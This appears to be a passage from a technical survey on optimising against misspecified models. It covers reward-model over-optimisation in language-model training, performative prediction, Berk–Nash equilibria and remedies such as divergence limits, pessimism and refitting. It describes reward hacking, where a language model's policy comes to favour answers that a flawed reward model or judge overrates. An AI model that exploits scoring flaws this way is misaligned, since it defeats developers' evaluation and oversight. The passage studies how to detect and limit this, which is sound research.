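Optimisation can also make misjudged cases more common. Suppose they are 1% of a language model's answers but score 2 points higher than the rest. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model ideally multiplies each answer's probability by exp(λ × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger λ means stronger optimisation. The misjudged share rises to 7% when λ is 1 and to 80% when λ is 3, so an audit of the original model's answers would greatly underestimate how common misjudged answers become.

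### When actions produce the next data

So far the fitted model has stayed the same while someone acted on it. In practice, people often refit a model to data that their own decisions helped to produce. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied what happens when the bank then changes its predictions. If raising a prediction by 1 raises the outcome by a, a model of outcomes fitted under the old predictions gains an extra mean squared error of

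a² × (mean squared change in the predictions).

As in the Lucas critique, this happens even if the model fitted the old data perfectly.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, asked where this process ends if the model is wrong. They extended Robert Berk's 1966 result about beliefs under a wrong model to people whose actions affect what they observe. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, two things are true of each person:

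1. Their actions are the best ones according to their beliefs.
2. Their beliefs include only parameter values with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, weighted by how often they take each action.

The best-fit value and the policy determine each other. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if people keep updating their beliefs and their behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

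In one of their examples, a monopolist with no costs can charge $2 or $10. Average sales are 34 at $2 and 2 at $10, so the lower price brings in $68 and the higher one $20. The monopolist does not know these averages and assumes that average sales equal a − bx at price x. The line 42 − 4x would fit both prices exactly, but the monopolist considers only values of a between 33 and 40 and of b between 3 and 3.5.

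| Prices charged | Best-fit line | Predicted revenue at $2 | Predicted revenue at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $2 | 40 − 3x | $68 | $100 |
| Always $10 | Many fit equally well | $54–60 | $20 |
| $2 in 35 periods out of 36 | 40 − 3.33x | $66.67 | $66.67 |

If the monopolist always charges $2, the best-fit line makes $10 look better, and if it always charges $10, the best-fit lines make $2 look better. The only equilibrium is to charge $2 in 35 periods out of 36 and $10 in the other, which makes the two prices look equally good.

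Average revenue is then $66.67, exactly as the model predicts, so the average does not reveal the error. The monopolist would notice it by looking at each price separately, since the model predicts sales of 6.67 at $10 and actual sales are 2. The mistake costs only about 2% of revenue here, but more data will not correct it.

Feedback can also make a wrong belief seem true. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor criticises students after poor performances and praises them after good ones. Performance varies by chance, so students tend to do better after a poor performance and worse after a good one, whatever the instructor says. An instructor who ignores this will conclude that criticism works and praise does harm, and will criticise more.

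But a wrong model sometimes leads to exactly the right action. Suppose a worker's income is their effort x plus luck that averages zero, the tax on an income of z is 0.1z², and effort has a cost of 0.15x². The best effort is 2. If luck is normally distributed, a worker who fits a straight line to past taxes will settle on an effort of 2, because the line's slope equals the average tax on an extra unit of income near their usual income. A worker who instead assumes that tax is a fixed share of income will settle on 2.5, because that model underestimates the tax on an extra unit.

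*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the idea to cases where an action affects later situations, and adds a stricter equilibrium that is robust to experimentation.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the optimiser can go. In the answer-length example, a one-page limit gives a true value of 3, which is much better than −5 but lower than the value of a two-page answer.

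In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising divergence from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true reward achieved at a given divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. A limit on divergence also permits larger changes in behaviour than it seems to. A model that always gives an answer it originally gave once in 10,000 attempts has a divergence of only log 10,000, or 9.2, which is less than the divergence produced by choosing the best of 60,000 answers.

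The right limit on divergence depends on how much data the developer has. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) argues that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of that logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then raise the largest possible gain by only about 40%. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the square-root prediction, although growth with the logarithm itself fitted almost as well. The theory assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward apart from random noise. If people's judgements are systematically biased, the safe limit could be lower.

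A developer can also find the limit by testing. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose how many answers each reward model should select from, and the other half to test that choice. In the six combinations where high scores were misleading, this raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 answers. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was under one point. To use this method, a developer must have answers that someone has checked for correctness, and can't learn from it what would happen with more answers than were tested.

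### Caution about unfamiliar options

A more selective remedy is to distrust high scores for options that are rare in the data. Suppose one option has averaged 0.6 over 10,000 trials and another scored 1 in its only trial. A cautious learner might subtract 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of trials, and so prefer the first option by 0.59 to 0. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that an ordinary optimiser needs data that cover every policy it might choose, while a cautious one can do as well as any policy the data cover.

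*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that caution can be necessary even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. In some cases, choosing by the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any amount of data n, while the loss from a cautious version shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

This kind of caution is less reliable when the model is misspecified, because it allows for errors from limited data but not for errors in the model's form. With a million observations of answers up to one page long, the fitted slope of 3 would have almost no uncertainty, and a learner that subtracted only that uncertainty would still choose five pages.

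The method Huang and colleagues propose avoids this problem by limiting how much more often the optimised model can give any answer than the original did. The loss is at most about √C × ε, where C is the coverage of the policy the developer wants to match and ε is the reward model's total error, whatever its cause. This bound does not weaken as the number of sampled answers grows. However, the method needs somewhat more samples than best-of-n sampling, and the developer has to choose how strict the limit should be. The method also gives up excellent answers that the original model hardly ever gives, since it cannot distinguish them from overrated ones.

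### Refitting along the way

The last remedy is to move a short distance, collect new data and fit the model again. A line fitted to answers between a and b pages long has a slope of 4 − (a + b). For answers of up to one page, the slope is 3, so the developer tries longer ones. Between one and two pages the slope is 1, and between 1.5 and 2.5 pages it is 0. The developer stops at two pages, the best length, without having a correct model.

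Refitting requires fresh feedback at every step, including on some answers that are too long. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay the same after each refit. Dividing a distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final true reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

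Yang and colleagues also tried a change that required fewer resources, scoring answers on a different random selection of the criteria at each step. With about half the criteria removed each time, the stronger judge's scores on science questions still fell by 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

Refitting also requires informative data. The monopolist's model can keep switching between two bad fits. A bank that always gives the same prediction to the same kind of customer may be unable to separate the prediction's effect from that of the customer's circumstances. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the bank can separate them if it records its predictions and varies them at random, but some customers would then pay a higher rate than its best estimate justifies.
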